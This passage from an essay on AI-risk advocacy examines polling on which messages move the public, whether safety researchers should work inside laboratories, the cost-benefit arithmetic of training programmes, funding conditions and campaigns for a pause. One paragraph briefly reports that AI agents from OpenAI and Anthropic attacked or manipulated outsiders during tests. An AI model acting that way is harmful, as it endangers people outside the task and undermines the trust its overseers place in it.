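Critics also suspect that companies want rules that would protect them from competitors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's plan for slowing AI because Anthropic is currently winning the race. This objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage. To avoid serving one company's interests, campaigners can ask whether a proposed rule would restrict the leader at least as much as its rivals.

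### Which messages people find compelling

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 people in the United States in October 2025. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This forced people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could call every message important.

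Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, whose results varied little with the wording. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk scoring lowest. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can change a theme's rank. The mental health theme scored poorly mainly because people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. People chose the theme's other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Different messages about extinction might also have done better, though Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than the wording.

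The test also measured only relative appeal. A person who found all 18 messages compelling still had to call some the least compelling, so the low score for existential risk doesn't mean such messages have no effect or put people off. Nobody in the study had to sign a petition or write to a politician. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely saw the threat to their own job as a reason for political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling message may therefore lead some people to take a course on using AI.

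Navigator Research's July 2026 poll provides some support for the result about children. Messages about harm to children and rising prices concerned people most, but this poll also measured reactions rather than actions.

The claim that the public can't be interested in extinction looks weaker than in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues noted that very few people searched the web for "AI extinction", and argued that people avoid reminders of death and struggle with dangers they have never experienced. Ten months later, Coxon's post about this danger had more than 110 million views. Views are not political action, but they show that the subject can reach a mass audience when the writer has just left a leading laboratory.

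People also rank concerns about AI differently when asked what the government should prioritise. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), from the polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults in late September. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A campaign about control therefore seems to start with nearly as much public support as one about jobs, although wanting human control is not the same as fearing extinction.

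The message also affects which laws people will ask for. Parents who fear for their children might be satisfied with age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about AI systems that improve themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about everyday harms will create demand for broader rules. People who worry about one AI risk tend to worry about others, so this could happen, but their study didn't test it.

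### Why worry affects policy views more than personal use

Worry about AI correlates far more strongly with support for restricting it than with avoiding it. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. They measured perceived risk by averaging how strongly people agreed that AI was likely to cause extinction and that it might harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. The table's last column is the squared correlation.

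| Measure | Correlation with perceived risk | Shared variation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support for banning some advanced AI | 0.64 | 41% |
| Support for slowing AI development | 0.60 | 36% |
| Exposure to AI systems and AI news | −0.11 | 1% |

People who perceived one standard deviation more risk from AI showed 0.49 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.59 more for bans than people with similar backgrounds, exposure to AI, and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself.

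Part of the contrast comes from the survey's method. People gave their views on risk and policy in the same sitting, on the same kind of scale, so someone who tends to agree with any statement would appear both worried and in favour of bans. The exposure measure combines using AI with seeing news about it, and worried people might use AI less but see more news about it. Still, the gap between 0.6 and −0.11 is large, and the weak link with exposure fits the other surveys of worry and use.

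People have good reason to act on worry through politics rather than in private, because a law applies to everyone. In the earlier example, one person who gave up chatbots lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 50 billion. Suppose the same person votes in an election that will decide whether a law removes the whole percentage point of risk that chatbot use adds, and that one vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. Voting takes an hour and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 ÷ 10 million, or 1 in a billion, which is 50 times as much as giving up chatbots does.

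Worried people may also see no contradiction between using AI and wanting to restrict it. Someone who fears that a company will lose control of its next model has no particular reason to avoid using the current one for everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe.

People who support an AI policy in a survey may not choose candidates based on it, since only 6% of registered voters put AI among their top two issues in mid-2026. Worried voters may also have nobody to vote for. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast, but 39% trusted neither party to handle it. Concern is more likely to change votes where candidates disagree about something specific. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres became prominent in major races before the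 midterm elections.

Campaigners have little reason to treat AI users as opponents. In Bullock and colleagues' data, exposure to AI correlated only weakly with support for a slowdown (−0.21) and for bans (−0.12). Navigator Research found in December 2025 that 70% of Americans were concerned about the growing use of AI and 77% used it, so a campaign that called concerned users hypocrites would insult at least 47% of Americans.

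Some heavy users may be good recruits. Trippenbach and colleagues use surveys from five countries to describe a group they call "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who use AI eagerly, worry about it acutely and protest more often than other people. They estimate that the group numbers about 20 million across those countries. But they chose it from twenty groups partly because its members worried about AI and were willing to act, so it is weak evidence about heavy users in general.

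### Inside or outside the laboratories

People who worry about AI disagree about whether safety researchers should work for the companies that build it. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends largely on how developers train, test and restrain their models, which gives careful people a reason to work for one. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. If he is right, worried researchers have considerable influence before they accept a job, as long as more than one company wants to hire them.

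Several prominent people who worry about AI risk have recently taken positions at AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, who had led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic to help design its chatbot's character (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Axios reports that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without better alignment methods.

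Joe Benton, by contrast, left Anthropic's safety team and planned to join METR, an outside evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. If so, one more safety researcher may not change how much a company invests in safety.

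AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked or manipulated outsiders during tests. Nolan reports that both companies then took steps to pause training while they investigated, which suggests that concern can affect decisions. But OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

Another worry is that people who work for a company, or have friends there, will stop criticising it. *What just happened?* argues that the AI safety community was unwilling to challenge companies building AGI until recently. Owning shares in the company adds to the pressure, as Kokotajlo's case shows. Yet Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly confirmed some of Coxon's accusations while leading safety teams at Anthropic, so employment doesn't always keep people quiet.

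Much of the disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks highly of Anthropic on the assumption that the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder, he thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. If Anthropic's methods can succeed, a good researcher can help most by making them work on the newest models. Otherwise, it may be more useful to press for rules that give everyone more time.

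Evaluators who work inside an AI company but are employed by someone else avoid part of the dilemma, because they can see unreleased systems without depending on the company for their salary. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and the arrangement had begun by November. The company still has some control over what the public learns. Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence about the pace of its research. A law could guarantee both access and the right to publish.

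No figures show whether safety researchers do more good inside AI laboratories or outside them. Laboratories could help answer this by recording how often their safety teams ask to delay or change a release, and what the company then does.

### When does a training programme pay?

A programme that trains safety researchers does good if the people it adds to safety work outweigh those it adds to capabilities work. Let *s₁* be the share of trainees who go into safety work and *s₀* the share who would have done so without training. Let *c₁* and *c₀* be the same shares for capabilities work, *V* the good that one safety worker does and *H* the harm that one capabilities worker does. Leaving aside its cost, the programme is worthwhile if

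(*s₁* − *s₀*) × *V* > (*c₁* − *c₀*) × *H*.

In the MATS alumni survey, 78% of respondents work on safety (*s₁*), counting independent alignment research. If we assume that 45% would have done so without the programme, and that training raises the share in capabilities work from 5% to 10%, then for every 100 trainees the programme adds 33 safety workers and 5 capabilities workers. It does more good than harm as long as one capabilities worker does less than 33 ÷ 5 = 6.6 times as much harm as one safety worker does good.

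The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Extra safety workers per 100 | Extra capabilities workers per 100 | Break-even ratio of harm to good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 60% of trainees do safety work, not 78% | 15 | 5 | 3.0 |
| 20% would have done safety work anyway, not 45% | 58 | 5 | 11.6 |
| 70% would have done safety work anyway | 8 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 15% of trainees do capabilities work, not 10% | 33 | 10 | 3.3 |
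| 6% of trainees do capabilities work | 33 | 1 | 33 |
| 5% of trainees do capabilities work | 33 | 0 | Pays at any ratio |

A one-point change in the capabilities shares moves the break-even ratio most. The ratio falls from 6.6 to 5.5 if one more trainee in 100 does capabilities work, but rises only to 6.8 if one more does safety work. The assumed 10% capabilities share may well be too high, because only 1.4% of the MATS respondents worked on capabilities. But the survey may have missed some alumni in capabilities jobs, and nobody knows how many of them would have taken such jobs without training.

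The 45% also matters because it could be far off. People who apply to MATS already want to do safety research, and many might have done it on their own. Tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place would give estimates of both missing baselines, *s₀* and *c₀*.

The ratio of harm to good is harder to estimate. Most engineers probably speed up AI very little, while a few speed it up a great deal, so the average depends heavily on those few, whom a small survey will miss. Some of them may do safety work. A survey of careers would have counted the developers of RLHF as safety researchers, however much they sped up AI.

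The formula can allow for this. Suppose that each safety worker also does a fraction *k* of the harm that a capabilities worker does. The break-even ratio becomes

33 ÷ (5 + 33*k*).

It falls from 6.6 to 4.0 if *k* is 0.1, and to 1.5 if *k* is 0.5. A programme therefore has to consider which safety research its trainees do, as well as how many leave for capabilities work.

### Screening and advising trainees

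A programme could try to reject applicants who are likely to end up in capabilities work. The case for screening is that each of them may do several times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. But careers are hard to predict from an interview, and applicants can easily say what the programme wants to hear.

Suppose that, of 100 applicants to a training programme, 10 would go on to capabilities work, 78 to safety work and 12 to something else. An interviewer rejects 70% of the first group but also 20% of everyone else. The programme then turns away 7 future capabilities workers and about 16 future safety workers. Even if everyone rejected stayed out of AI, screening would do more good than harm only if a capabilities worker did more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a safety worker does good. The benefit is smaller in practice because a rejected engineer can take a capabilities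 job without the training.

Advising trainees costs less and excludes nobody. A programme could teach them how RLHF became part of ChatGPT, and ask them to test whether their methods make models more capable as well as safer. Ren and colleagues also recommend that safety researchers avoid problems that bigger models will solve anyway. No study has tested whether such advice changes anyone's career or research.

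Programmes could also address people's ordinary reasons for joining an AI laboratory, such as gaining engineering experience, strengthening their CV and building savings. Funders could make these benefits available elsewhere by paying independent groups enough to hire experienced engineers and rent computing power.

### Conditions on grants and investments

A funder has the most influence before handing over the money, so it makes sense to ask for safety commitments then. A grant-maker could require a laboratory to admit outside evaluators, and an investor could pay in instalments that depend on the laboratory keeping its promises.

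Such promises have a discouraging history. The ban on weapons work that DeepMind's founders obtained from Google did not last, Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board lasted only four years, and Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause training. Even Jaan Tallinn, who invested to gain influence, thinks his plan failed.

Conditions on funding have little effect when a company can raise the same money elsewhere. Investors worried about AI risk led Anthropic's first two funding rounds, but those rounds made up 0.5% of all the money it has raised. Strict terms can also drive a start-up to investors who set no conditions. Conditions should work better for universities and non-profit groups that need a new grant every year. A funder could ask them to report how each safety method affects a model's general abilities, and refuse to renew the grant if they don't.

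### Campaigning for a pause

Some worried people think field-builders should focus on stopping AI development. Nate Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants it to stop, and Tallinn said in December 2026 that companies must stop using AI to build more AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence.

Amodei calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and people would lose its benefits. But he now wants to slow it down. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology (Amodei). He believes that with today's models, one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. President Trump has resisted a slowdown,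 saying China would gain an advantage.

The strongest reason to campaign is that a common limit could reduce risk far more than one careful company could. In Gan's model, such a limit cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%, so a campaign that made the limit one percentage point more likely would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.7 points. Gan's 75% is illustrative, and nobody knows whether gaining that one point would take 100 campaigners or 10,000. Campaigners are also unlikely to end up doing capabilities work, which is the main danger of technical training.

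A failed campaign for a pause may achieve nothing, while a technical safety method can still be useful without a pause. But campaigning and technical work also depend on each other. Technical experts have to check that companies obey a limit on AI research, and a pause achieves little unless someone uses the time to make AI safer.

### Recommendations and the evidence behind them

None of these recommendations has strong evidence, which would require studies that recorded what people did. "Moderate" means several large surveys agree, "weak" means the support comes from a few studies, models or cases, and "none" means it comes from reasoning alone.

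| Recommendation | Evidence | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat AI users as possible supporters of regulation | Moderate | Many people in several polls both worry about AI and use it |
| Ask people to support common rules before asking them to give up AI | Weak | One survey links worry to policy views much more than to exposure |
| Choose messages for the law they should lead to, and test them by what people do | Weak | Two tests of messages, both based on stated reactions |
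| Avoid dwelling on AI's abilities when warning about its dangers | None | No experiment has measured the effect on use, careers or investment |
| Give evaluators who don't work for the laboratories a legal right to access | Weak | Anthropic's redactions and the accounts of current and former staff |
| Follow everyone who applies to a training programme, including those it rejects | None | The break-even calculation depends on what they would have done anyway |
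| Advise trainees about capabilities work, and don't screen them until someone shows that predictions are accurate | None | Invented error rates and one well-documented case, RLHF |
| Make funding conditions enforceable, and use them where the recipient needs the next payment | Weak | Promises at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that did not last |
| Prefer a common limit on AI research to a pause by one company | Weak | Models of races and Anthropic's decision to drop its promise |
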